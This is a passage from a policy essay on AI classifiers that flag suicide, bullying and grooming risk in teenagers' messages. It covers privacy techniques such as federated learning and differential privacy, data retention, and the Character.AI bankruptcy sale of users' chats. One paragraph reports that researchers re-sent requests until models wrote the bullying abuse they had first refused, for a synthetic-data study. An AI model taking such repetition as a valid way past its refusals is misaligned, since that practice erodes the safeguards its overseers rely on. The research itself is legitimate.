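| Depression or no depression | 80% | 76% and 78% |
| Suicidal thoughts or depression without them | 60% | 68% and 72% |
| Any sign of suicide risk in a user's posts | 51% | 73% and 87% |

The phone model, Menta, kept up on stress and depression but did badly on suicide risk, the danger schools and chatbot companies most want to detect. In the last task, about 78 per cent of the users showed some sign of risk, so a program that flagged everyone would have been right more often than Menta. Zhang and colleagues had trained Menta to give equal weight to users with and without signs of risk, which makes it less likely to favour the larger group, but its score of 51 per cent is still close to chance.

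Menta was also trained on Reddit posts, which are usually longer and more explicit than a teenager's private messages. *Beyond Scale* (2025), which compares small models with GPT-4 on mental health text, argues that local processing avoids sending some of the most sensitive personal data to outside servers. That is an advantage, but current evidence suggests that a local model would miss more signs of suicide risk. A family with an older or cheaper phone might also be unable to run the model.

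No human reviewer checks a warning that only the teenager sees. She can dismiss a false alarm, so the lack of review matters much more when the warning is correct and she doesn't believe it. In *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning*, Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues (2025) propose a grooming detector that would warn only the user, who could then leave the conversation or report the other person. They acknowledge that this would work less well for victims who trust their abuser. Telling a parent or social worker would probably lead to more reports but would also reduce the victim's privacy.

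A private warning can at least come with practical help. Lu and colleagues had a language model suggest replies to 100 harassing messages or runs of messages. Three young adults compared the suggestions with what the teenagers had done, without knowing which was which. They found the suggestions more helpful in about 80 per cent of cases, but thought the teenagers' own replies sounded much more natural. Nobody sent the suggested replies, so we don't know whether they would have stopped the harassment. The model that wrote them is also far too large to run on a phone.

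### A scanner at home

A family could also put the classifier on a separate device in the home. *A Privacy-Preserving Architecture for the Protection of Adolescents in Online Social Networks* (Charalambous, Papagiannis and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype called the Cybersafety Family Advice Suite. A small box connected to the family's router decrypts the child's Facebook and Twitter traffic and runs classifiers for bullying, grooming and other dangers. It also checks the YouTube videos the child visits. When it detects something, a cartoon character in the child's browser explains the problem and offers advice, and the parent may also receive an alert.

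Parents choose what to see, but a setting takes effect only when the child approves it, and it expires after six months. The child can also refuse to let the box send data to the central server that trains the classifiers. These rights are stronger than those most school software gives students, though a parent may still get the child's approval by insisting.

The box sends less data to an outside company but stores more on the home device. It has to decrypt traffic that only the child's browser and the social network could otherwise read, and it saves the content in a local database for analysis. A burglar, a hacker or a parent with the password might be able to read much of that content. The prototype also covered only websites in a browser, so a teenager could avoid it by opening the app on her phone and switching to mobile data.

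Charalambous and colleagues gave questionnaires to 30 children aged 12 to 16 and 12 parents or guardians who had tried the system. Most of the children said they would let it notify their guardians. The study didn't measure how often the whole system gave correct warnings. The separate speed test used a virtual machine in Google's cloud as the "home" box, so the results don't show how well a cheap home device would perform.

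### Scanning and deleting

If the home box fails, the browser sends the child's activity to the central server instead. The server analyses it and automatically deletes it, whether or not it has found anything. With this scan-and-delete approach, the operator still receives the content, but a hacker who breaks in after the deletion won't find it.

Deletion makes slow patterns harder to detect. Bullying often consists of repeated small insults, and a system that deletes each message immediately can't tell whether an insult is the first or the twentieth. Most detectors need to keep only recent messages, though. The grooming detector that Chehbouni and colleagues tested examines 50 messages at a time, moves forward one message at a time, and raises a warning if it classifies at least five of the last ten groups as grooming. Ten overlapping groups cover only 59 messages, so the phone or server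 could delete anything older. To detect bullying, the system could keep a count of insults from each sender and delete the insults themselves.

Shorter retention periods can greatly reduce how much data a leak could expose. If Gaggle's roughly 10 billion items a year arrived evenly, its 30-day limit for harmless material would leave about 820 million in storage at any moment, compared with about 27 million under a one-day limit.

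The drawback of deleting data is that nobody can investigate it later. In Lawrence, for example, the photography students needed their own copies to prove Gaggle's mistake. A school that deleted everything after a day would protect students from leaks but also destroy evidence of its own mistakes. The same problem arises if a girl realises months later that a man was grooming her. Her phone may still have the messages, unless he has deleted them from the chat.

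Different kinds of data therefore need different deletion dates. A district could delete unflagged writing within hours and keep a flagged passage until a counsellor has closed the case and the student has had time to challenge the alert. It could keep counts of correct and false alerts for years, since measuring precision doesn't require names. The EU's 12-month limit for suspected abuse in private messages is a maximum, and many cases would need far less time. A student who disputes an alert should be able to pause the deletion of her record.

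### What the responder needs to see

A system that has to keep a passage does not have to show it to everyone who receives an alert. *YouthSafe* (2025) describes a classifier for young people's chats with AI that returns only a "safe" or "unsafe" label for each side of the conversation and codes for the kinds of risk. A company could share that result without sharing the chat.

The home system that Charalambous and colleagues designed has three alert levels. The lowest tells a parent only that "John might be a victim of cyberbullying". The middle level adds the name of the suspected bully. The highest also links to the parts of the chat the classifier flagged. The child has to approve the setting, but the highest level is the default, so a family that never discusses the options gets the least private one. A better default would be the lowest level, with the child able to reveal more.

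As with risk scores, a brief alert can hide a mistake. In this system, the bullying detector estimates how angry, frustrated and sad the child is, and sends an alert if any estimate exceeds 65 per cent. A boy complaining to a friend about a lost football match might trigger it, and a parent who saw only the word "cyberbullying" might question him about bullying.

A system should share only the detail each recipient needs to do their job. An ambulance crew needs a girl's name, her location and anything she may have swallowed, but not her messages to her boyfriend. A counsellor who has to judge whether a threat is serious probably needs the girl's exact words and a few lines around them. Her parents may need to know only that she is in danger and how to keep her safe tonight. A system could first show the counsellor the type and urgency of the concern, and show the passage only if the counsellor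 asks for it. In an emergency, that extra step should take seconds.

### Learning from donated conversations

All these methods need a working classifier, which someone must first train. Real conversations between teenagers are the best training data, but few teenagers would want a company to take them, so researchers have asked young people to donate their messages.

The largest project discussed here collected 32,055 Instagram conversations from 195 Americans aged 13 to 21. *Calculating Connection vs. Risk* (2025) reports that participants uploaded their archives through a purpose-built website and received a $50 gift card, and that minors needed a parent's consent. *Unfiltered* (2025) reports a total of more than seven million messages, which the research team kept on secure university storage instead of individual computers.

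Donors can also label their own conversations, which gives researchers the view of someone who was there and means fewer strangers have to read everything. Researchers may still analyse the messages that donors didn't flag. LGBTQ+ donors flagged 1,468 messages in 808 conversations, and *Examining the Unique Online Risk Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes of LGBTQ+ versus Heterosexual Youth* (2024) analysed all 216,332 messages in those conversations, or about 147 for every message flagged.

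Ding and colleagues did more to keep people from reading the messages. Their software replaced names, places and account details before the analysis, and no researcher looked at the messages. The language models ran inside a secure computing environment, so no outside AI company received any text. The team didn't assume that removing names had made the messages anonymous and has not released them publicly.

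The team could avoid reading messages because it compared the models' predictions with questionnaire answers. But researchers need people to label examples if they want to train a classifier to recognise individual insults or threats. In Lu and colleagues' study, seven people labelled 14,604 messages after software had removed identifying details.

Donation gives a teenager a real choice, but it gives none to the people who wrote to her. In the study by Ding and colleagues, the 80 donors had written only 31.6 per cent of the 2.4 million messages. The rest came from their 7,970 conversation partners, so each donor made a decision for about 100 other people on average.

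Donors may also differ from the teenagers a system most needs to understand. In the wider study by Ding and colleagues, 103 of the 237 adolescents donated their messages. The larger Instagram project accepted only people who had exchanged messages with at least 15 others, which excluded the most isolated. Discussing MOSafely, an expert told Ma and colleagues that teenagers in serious danger may also be reluctant to donate.

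### Training on invented conversations

Developers can avoid using real teenagers' messages by having a language model write examples. This synthetic data is inexpensive, exposes no identifiable donor, and can include dangers that are rare in real life. However, a classifier trained on it may learn to detect bullying as the model writes it, which may differ from how teenagers bully each other.

In *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) compared bullying conversations written by AI models with ones written by teenagers. GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 each wrote group chats among 11 fictional teenagers: a victim, two bullies and four supporters on each side. If a model refused to write the abuse, the researchers repeated the request until it did.

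The invented chats got the general structure right, including who spoke in which role and the imbalance of power between bully and victim, but each model got different details wrong. GPT toned down the abuse, Grok exaggerated it, and Llama came closest overall but made the roles too similar. None of the three accurately reproduced how a conflict develops over time.

A classifier trained only on GPT's conversations might therefore treat ordinary teenage cruelty as unusually serious, while one trained on Grok's might miss quieter bullying. Kazemi and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which classifiers trained on synthetic data performed nearly as well as those trained on authentic data. But close results on a test don't guarantee that a classifier has learned how real bullying works. The "authentic" conversations used as the standard of realism in the new comparison were themselves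 role-play. Teenagers acted out assigned parts in four scenarios, such as classmates mocking a boy who does ballet.

Synthetic data seems most useful as a supplement to real data. A developer could train a first version of the system on invented chats and use a much smaller set of donated ones to correct and test it.

### Training without collecting the messages

Federated learning lets developers train on real messages while leaving them on people's phones. It works in rounds:

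1. A central server sends the current classifier to a selection of phones.
2. Each phone trains the classifier a little further on its own messages.
3. The phone sends back the changes to the classifier, but not the messages.
4. The server averages the changes from all the phones and starts another round with the improved version.

The changes can still reveal something about the messages that produced them. If one phone's update makes the classifier much more sensitive to a particular nickname, someone who studies the update may infer that the nickname appeared on that phone. The finished classifier can leak similar information.

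Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on such leaks by adding random noise. Let M be the training process, including the noise. Let x and x′ be two sets of training data that are identical except that one includes a particular girl's messages and the other doesn't. S is any set of possible results. The process satisfies differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every S:

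Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Including the girl's messages can make any result more likely only up to a limit. The number ε (epsilon) sets that limit, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance, such as one in 100,000, for cases that exceed the limit.

Suppose someone tests the finished classifier to find out whether the girl's messages were in the training data. If they were not, the test comes out positive 10 per cent of the time. If they were, then with ε = 1 and ignoring δ, it comes out positive at most about 27 per cent of the time (10 per cent multiplied by *e*, which is about 2.72). A positive result gives the snooper a reason for suspicion, but it is far from proof. With ε = 0.5, the maximum would be about 16 per cent.

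The guarantee depends on how much of a girl's data it covers. Some systems protect only one training example at a time, so the limit weakens as she contributes more. With ε = 1 for each example, the 10 per cent could rise to 74 per cent for two examples. For three, the formula gives more than 100 per cent, which is no limit. A teenager may contribute thousands of messages, so she needs a guarantee that covers everything on her phone.

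### The grooming experiment

Chehbouni and colleagues tested whether a grooming detector would still work after this kind of training. They simulated 10,000 phones using PANC, a dataset of grooming conversations and ordinary online chats. Software converted each stretch of conversation into a list of 768 numbers, which a simple classifier used to learn to distinguish grooming from ordinary chats. The server chose 1,000 phones in each of 100 training rounds.

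Most phones contain no grooming chats to train on, so the researchers gave every phone 20 shared examples, half of them grooming. A classifier trained on shared examples alone caught 98 per cent of the groomers but wrongly flagged 24 per cent of ordinary chats, so the private data on the phones made a large difference.

They added noise in three different places:

- **To the messages' numerical form, on the phone.** The training software never works with the exact data, so this gives some protection even from the company that runs the system.
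- **During training, on the phone.** The training software uses the real messages, but the phone adds noise before it sends its update. This protects individual examples from the server and from anyone who later obtains the classifier.
- **To the combined updates, on the server.** This protects everything a user contributed from people who obtain the finished classifier. It doesn't protect the user from the server, which receives the updates before the noise is added.

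The main measure, F-latency, multiplies F1 by a score for speed, and a perfect detector would score 1. Speed matters because a correct warning is less useful after the girl has agreed to meet the man.

| Training method | Groomers found | False positives among ordinary chats | F-latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages on one server, no noise | 95% | 7% | 0.63 |
| Federated, no noise | 85% | 3% | 0.64 |
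| Federated, noise in the messages' numerical form | 64% | 2% | 0.52 |
| Federated, noise during training on the phone | 86% | 4% | 0.61 |
| Federated, noise added by the server | 86% | 3% | 0.63 |

Compared with training on one server, federated learning by itself barely lowered the combined measure. It found fewer groomers but also raised fewer false alarms. Noise added by the server had almost no further effect.

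Adding noise to the messages' numerical form harmed detection much more. The detector missed over a third of the groomers and sometimes needed more than 1,500 messages to raise a warning, compared with about 600 at most for the other private versions. With stronger noise, F-latency fell to 0.06. At the milder setting in the table, an attacker could still match 34 per cent of the disguised data to the originals.

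The middle option's F-latency of 0.61 at ε = 1 and 0.57 at ε = 0.5 looks like a good compromise, but those values of ε apply each time a phone takes part. In the simulation, each phone would take part about ten times on average, so adding up the limits at ε = 1 would give ε = 10, which would guarantee almost no privacy. More exact accounting gives a lower total, and a service with millions of users would select each phone much less often. Even so, the result isn't directly comparable with the result for noise added by the server, where ε = 1 covers the whole training process.

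A company that users trust could therefore give them strong protection against outsiders with almost no loss of accuracy. Users who don't trust the company have to accept either a weaker guarantee or a worse detector. Chehbouni and colleagues suggest adding secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets a server combine updates without seeing them individually. This could reduce the need for trust, but they did not test it.

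### How far the results carry over

The grooming conversations in PANC, like those in the PAN 2012 competition, involve adult volunteers posing as children, not real victims. The volunteers often tried to get the men they were chatting with to be sexually explicit and to arrange a meeting. The ordinary chats came from forums where strangers talk, so the detector had few examples of conversations between friends, couples or relatives to learn from. A teenager's flirting with her boyfriend might resemble the grooming cases more than the ordinary chats in the test.

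*Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz, 2025) reports another weakness in detectors trained on vigilante and police chats. The language model learned to score grooming risk, but its scores varied most in high-risk conversations. The paper attributes this to groomers' indirect language.

Federated learning might eventually supply better examples, because phones could train the classifier on conversations that users report. But this depends on users recognising grooming and labelling it correctly. A girl who trusts the man grooming her will not report him, and her phone may then train the classifier to treat his messages as normal.

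Differential privacy also works less well for conversations because each one is stored on at least two phones. If a girl messages four friends that she is pregnant, the secret is on five phones. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each user then becomes ε = 5 for the secret, which is almost no protection. Chehbouni and colleagues warn companies not to tell users that protecting their data means protecting their privacy.

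The larger limit is that federated learning and differential privacy protect only the data used to train the classifier. The finished model still has to read a teenager's messages to judge them. Neither method determines whether that happens on her phone or on a company's server, how long anyone keeps the text, or who receives the alert. A school could buy a classifier with an excellent privacy guarantee for the teenagers in its training data and still use it to read its own students' diaries.

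Cryptography can also let a server check messages for signs of risk without access to their text. With homomorphic encryption, a phone encrypts a message, a server runs the classifier on the encrypted version, and only the phone can decrypt the result. This could help teenagers whose phones are too weak to run a good classifier, although computing on encrypted data is much slower. But if the phone then has to send the result to a parent or school, encryption won't keep them from learning that the teenager may be suicidal.

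## How can the data be kept from other uses?

Even a detection system that collects little data usually produces a file of alerts, scores and flagged passages. A school that bought the software to prevent suicides can also use the file to punish a student for swearing. A company can use it to train new products. The people who find new uses for the data often have permission to see it, so they rarely need to break in.

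### Discipline and policing

Schools can easily turn monitoring into discipline because the same adults often handle both. Gaggle's alerts can go to a principal, who also decides on suspensions. Marana warns students that monitoring can lead to discipline and lists punishment among its declared aims, so using the data to punish students there isn't a change of purpose.

Police can also want records that schools keep to help children. In 2020, the Tampa Bay Times reported that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, had a list of about 420 schoolchildren it considered likely to become criminals. The office used grades and attendance records from the school district and abuse histories from the state's child welfare agency, so a child could look more suspicious to the police because an adult had hurt her. The district and the sheriff narrowed their data-sharing agreement in 2021, after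 the newspaper exposed the list.

### Advertising and product development

BetterHelp, an online counselling company that also ran a service for teenagers, promised customers that it would keep their health information private. But according to the US Federal Trade Commission, it revealed that customers had sought therapy by giving their email addresses to Facebook, Snapchat and others to better target its advertising. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

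Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit that counsels people by text message, many of them teenagers, passed anonymised conversations to Loris, a for-profit company that it had helped to create and partly owned. Loris used them to develop software that helps customer-service staff deal with upset customers. The charity had a sympathetic reason to share the data, since Loris had promised it part of the revenue, which could have paid for more counselling. When Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022, Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed identifying details and that its terms of service disclosed the sharing.

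Consent was the weak point, because someone thinking about suicide is unlikely to study terms of service before texting for help, and few would guess that the conversation might improve a sales tool. Three days after the article, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

Public criticism worked quickly here because Crisis Text Line depends on volunteers, donors and the trust of the people who text it. A company that is about to close has much less to lose from public criticism.

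### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, including some that pose as therapists. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Several families had sued over their children's suicides or self-harm. The chief executive blamed the bankruptcy on legal costs, the struggle to become profitable and investors' fear of lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*

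Character.AI offered its platform for sale together with the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to people registered as minors. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and internet address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026).

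People wrote most of these chats for fun or companionship, and Character.AI did not collect them for risk detection. But detection systems analyse this kind of conversation, and the risk scores exist only because the company was looking for danger. A score that should have helped a girl get support had become part of a package for bidders. Monitoring companies can also go bankrupt, and bankruptcy law has no special rule for suicide alerts.

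The company argued that its privacy policy allowed the transfer. This matters because American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data only if the policy in force on the day of the filing prohibits it. In that case, the sale must either comply with the policy or go before a judge, who is advised by an independent privacy ombudsman. Congress added the rule in 2005, a few years after Toysmart, a bankrupt toy shop, tried to sell customer data that it had promised never to share. A Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the data destroyed. Because the rule protects customers only when a company has firmly promised not to sell their data, it also gives companies a reason to avoid making that promise.

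Character.AI made inconsistent promises about sharing users' data. Its policy stated that it did not sell personal information for money, but also let it transfer data if the company was sold. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer. The update may have changed little on this point, because a version from August 2025 already had a clause on business transfers, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The chatbot itself told users who asked that it would share nothing without their permission.

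### What the court has decided

At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule objections to the auction rules, and he approved the rules on 4 November. At first he only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reported that by 18 November, after pressure from the states, he had ordered that one be appointed. The ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, advises the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy, but she can't veto it.

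Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the opening bid for Character.AI's platform, offering $10 million in a deal that put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The company was formed one day before Character.AI chose it. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, warning that the buyer could ignore deletion requests, use the chats for any purpose and resell them. They wanted the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

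Shannon accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The US Trustee and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections to Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The attorneys general maintained theirs.

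Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a $20 million licence that covers some of the technology but no chats. Character.ai said on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no accounts of users under 18, or their associated data, would go to the buyer. Shannon has not yet approved either sale. He plans to hear both on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete them around the end of the month.

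Excluding minors is a large concession, and the objections probably helped bring it about, but it still fails to protect some of the people it should. In 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters, which gave teenagers a reason to register as adults. A woman who is 18 now may have written her most private messages at 16. The company hasn't said whether those messages go to the buyer, or what will happen to the chats it holds back. Holding them back would keep them from Smirks and Pangs, but someone still has to delete them.

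Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of data. It says the buyer will keep the platform running and needs the chats so that users can continue their conversations. This is a reasonable argument for transferring the chats of adults who would hate to lose years of writing. But it doesn't justify giving the buyer a risk score from a crisis two years ago, or letting it use the chats for other purposes.

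### A purpose precise enough to break

A written purpose is useful only if it rules out some uses. "To keep students safe" could cover a call from a counsellor, a suspension or a tip to the police, while "to tell a trained counsellor when a student may be at risk of suicide" covers only the call. A good purpose clause also names who may receive the data and states that any later change applies only to data collected after the change.

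Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI shows why the last condition matters. The state accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data to fine tune" its language model, according to the law firm FKKS. If the allegation is true, even a teenager who read the terms carefully when she signed up would not have known how the company would use her chats.

In Europe, data protection authorities can enforce purpose limitation directly. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general mostly have to show that a company deceived people or treated them unfairly. This is easier to show when the company made a specific promise, so a cautious company may prefer to make vague promises.

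Even a precise promise may not bind the police. In 2020, Singapore's government assured people that it would use data from its Covid app, TraceTogether, only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it acknowledged that the police could demand the data under existing law and had done so in a murder investigation. Parliament then limited police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime. Similarly, a school district that promises students that suicide alerts won't reach the police would still have to comply with a search warrant.

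### Keeping the records apart

Storing data separately makes forbidden uses harder. A school district could send self-harm alerts only to counsellors and give discipline staff no login to the alert system. It could also store flagged passages under code numbers, keep the list of names elsewhere, and log every time someone connects the two. A principal who wanted to search a student's old alerts before a suspension hearing would then have to ask a counsellor, who could refuse.

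The organisation that holds the data has to enforce these controls every day, and it may have a reason to relax them. In Vancouver, access control failed when people who wanted to respond quickly left screenshots unlocked. Character.AI linked chats, profiles, internet addresses and risk scores instead of separating them. Keeping the scores in a separate system would have made it easier to leave them out of the sale.

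Small schools can't always separate the roles of responding to risks and enforcing discipline. If the only person trained to respond to a suicide threat is also the deputy head in charge of discipline, a technical barrier will achieve little. The school then needs a rule about how she may use what she learns.

### Bans on punishment and profit

A legislature or school board could forbid schools to punish students for anything a self-harm classifier finds. A student could then enforce the ban by citing it at a suspension hearing, without suing for damages. Violence is the difficult exception, because a message may contain both a suicide plan and a threat to classmates. A workable ban would let the school protect the classmates but not suspend the student for drugs or insults found in the same message.

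Other laws can override a ban on using the data for other purposes. Tennessee's duty to report threats of mass violence would still apply, even if the threat was a joke. A school district can also break its own rule, as the Lawrence district allegedly did with its exemption for student journalists.

Bans on commercial use are stronger, at least as written. California's student privacy law continues to limit how student data can be used after another company buys the education business that holds it. The attorneys general wanted similar protection in the Character.AI case, but the California law covers services for schools, not chatbots that teenagers use at home.

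Enforcement tends to come late. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused Edmodo, a classroom platform, of using children's data for advertising without proper consent. Edmodo had already closed its American service. It agreed to a $6 million penalty, which the commission suspended because the company couldn't pay.

### Contract terms that survive a sale

The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions in October for anyone who acquired Character.AI's platform and data. The company's 48-page model contract for bidders included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The judge could still add conditions when he approves the sale. The Consumer Federation of America raised one of the main fears, that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats (Rijo, 2026, *What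 the therapist bot heard*).

Experts disagree about how much the old privacy policy protects users after a sale. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by the policy but could change its practices with users' consent, which it might get by offering incentives. The attorneys general read the proposed terms as leaving the buyer free to ignore the policy. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) also describes a plan to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, so users would be unwise to rely on any promise in the old policy that isn't also in the court order.

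The sale of 23andMe, a DNA-testing company with about 13 million customers, suggests that objectors can win limits on how a buyer handles data even if they can't block the sale. In June 2025, 29 states and the District of Columbia joined Texas and California in challenging the sale. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe’s Proposed Bankruptcy Sale Prompts States’ Challenge* (2025) reported their argument that the transfer needed customers' explicit consent. The court approved the sale that month without such consent. But the buyer, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, agreed to follow the existing privacy policies, let customers delete their data at any time, and pass genetic data on only to a qualified American buyer that accepted the same policies.

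These terms are much stronger than an ordinary privacy policy because they also bind later buyers, but they need someone to enforce them. A school district that signed a contract with a monitoring company can sue over a breach, but a teenager who clicked "accept" at 14 may have no practical way to sue, and she might never learn that another company has her data. Her best protection is a court order that state attorneys general can enforce.

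Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". The two cases don't quite support this, since states forced concessions in both. But the states did so only because they noticed the sale and had lawyers available to respond.

### Deletion on exit

Data a company has deleted can't be part of a sale. Deletion on exit means the company erases a teenager's records when she leaves the school or closes her account, or when the school's contract ends. Gaggle's rules for incident records work roughly like this. A chatbot company could delete a user's records after, say, a year without a login.

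Companies should delete each record once it reaches a fixed age, rather than rely on a promise to erase everything when they file for bankruptcy. American courts often refuse to enforce contract clauses that take effect only because one party has gone bankrupt, so such a promise might fail. With a fixed age limit, most of the data would already be gone by the time of the filing.

Leaving deletion to users is also risky. Character.AI has told users that they can delete their accounts, but this helps only people who hear about the sale and remember their login. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that nobody has established whether his chats are still in the company's data.

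Schools are often slow to delete data. In December 2024, a hacker broke into PowerSchool, which stores records for thousands of school districts, and stole data that included records of people who had left school decades earlier. PowerSchool paid a ransom and received an assurance that the hacker had deleted the data, but a few months later someone used the data to extort individual districts.

Courts can also stop companies from deleting data. In May 2025, during a copyright lawsuit brought by newspapers, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. The order to keep new conversations ended that September. If a teenager deleted a chat about self-harm during those months, OpenAI had to keep it, even though the teenager had no part in the lawsuit.

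### Deleting the model

If Character.AI erased every minor's chats, its models would still have learned from them. Jones notes that models can retain personal information from their training data, and that people can sometimes extract it. The company would also keep the commercial benefit. Smirks and Pangs is buying the models, so leaving out minors' accounts would not solve either problem.

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models along with the data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required this of Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children under 13. The attorneys general cited these cases when they asked Shannon to exclude models trained on sensitive data. The European Data Protection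 Board has also listed deleting a model as a possible remedy.

A teenager usually can't order this herself. A regulator or court has to, and it needs to know which data trained which model. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told the proposed buyer that it had records showing this in material respects, including which consents applied. If those records are accurate, the usual excuse that nobody can trace the data would be much weaker.

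Removing only the minors' influence is hard because training adjusts the whole model to all the data together. The dependable method is to train again without their chats, which is expensive for a large model. A developer can plan for this by dividing the training data into parts, for example 20, training a separate small model on each, and combining the models' answers. Removing one user then means retraining only one small model. But if 20 random users ask for removal, their chats will be in about 13 parts on average, so about 13 models need retraining and most of the saving is lost. The method works better if the developer puts all the minors' chats in the same part from the start. Splitting the data can also make the system less accurate.

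Model deletion can harm teenagers too. If a company trained its suicide classifier on unlawfully obtained chats, an order to delete the classifier immediately might leave users without detection for months. A regulator could instead let the company keep using the classifier only for detection while it trains a replacement. The regulator could also set a short, fixed deadline, since the company would otherwise have little reason to hurry.

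### The cost to research

Researchers have a serious objection to strict limits. Nobody can find out whether alerts help students without linking the alerts to what happened afterwards, which is a new use of the data. The study of Bark's records relied on data the company had gathered to monitor schools. Crisis Text Line learned from its own conversations that the names of common painkillers signalled an emergency more strongly than the word "suicide", and it used such findings to answer the most urgent texts first. A rule that allowed texts to be used only for the original conversation would have prevented this.

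If a district erases all of its data on students when they graduate, researchers can study only short-term outcomes. To learn whether students flagged at 14 are doing better at 20, they need some record of who those students were.

Asking permission separately for research would solve part of this. More than 80 per cent of 23andMe's customers had chosen to take part in its medical research, according to *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri). This suggests that researchers can still find participants when people have a real choice. But those customers were curious enough to buy a DNA test, and a teenager whom software has just reported to her school may be much less willing to take part.

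Some research could go ahead without individual permission if outsiders approved the question in advance and the researchers worked inside a secure system, as Ding and colleagues did with donated messages. The researchers could take out statistics but not conversations. American researchers can also get a Certificate of Confidentiality, which protects identifiable research data from most court demands. A school's own file of alerts has no such protection, so a copy held for research can be better protected from the police than the original.

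For long-term studies, a district could ask students before they leave whether a research body may keep a coded record of the alert and contact them later. The district would delete the passages of students who did not agree and keep only the totals. The sample would miss some of the most troubled students, and researchers would have to report how many had refused.

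## Who should be able to check these systems?

Parents, students and researchers mostly have to rely on what a school or company says about how well its monitoring works, and some have gone to court to learn more. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute and SMU Law Clinic Seek Immediate Release of Records* describes one such lawsuit. In 2023 the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, asked the Grapevine-Colleyville school district in Texas for records about its monitoring of students' school devices. The district refused to release them in full, and the institute sued on 12 March 2025.

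The Grapevine-Colleyville school district argued that Texas law lets it keep secret the keywords and websites it monitors or blocks, because publishing them would expose its network to attack. The Knight First Amendment Institute replied that the district had given no basis for this claim. The trial court ruled for the district on 12 March 2026, and the Institute's *Knight Institute v. Grapevine-Colleyville Independent School District* lists the case as concluded.

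Public records can reveal mistakes that nobody outside a school would otherwise find. The institute notes that records obtained by EFF showed software flagging visits to pages containing the text of Genesis or *Romeo and Juliet*, or material about Martin Luther King Jr. Districts can also customise a supplier's standard list, so parents may not be able to learn what their own school is looking for from the supplier's general description.

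Until 2025, a school could at least check whether a company had signed the Student Privacy Pledge. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, and a software trade association created the pledge in 2014 as a set of about a dozen promises (Future of Privacy Forum, *Student Privacy Pledge*, 2025). Nearly 500 companies signed it, including Gaggle and GoGuardian. The Forum retired it on 25 April 2025, saying that more than 40 states had since passed student privacy laws and that many of these went further than the pledge. A Forum official also said that the pledge was not designed for the problems AI raises (Mollenkamp, *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away*, 2025).

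Signing the Student Privacy Pledge never proved that a company kept its promises. Ferrari (2021), writing for EFF in *FPF's 2020 Student Privacy Pledge*, argued that loopholes made the pledge a false assurance. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student Privacy Pledge*, the Forum tried several times to get more information from PowerSchool after its breach, then removed it from the list of signatories. But regulators could enforce the promises, and companies are still bound by them for data they collected while they were signatories. The Forum planned to keep the list public only until the end of July 2025, so a parent may now struggle to identify those companies.

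### What a school can inspect

GoGuardian told Mollenkamp that it would keep meeting the pledge's requirements. A district has to rely on its contract to confirm such a statement.

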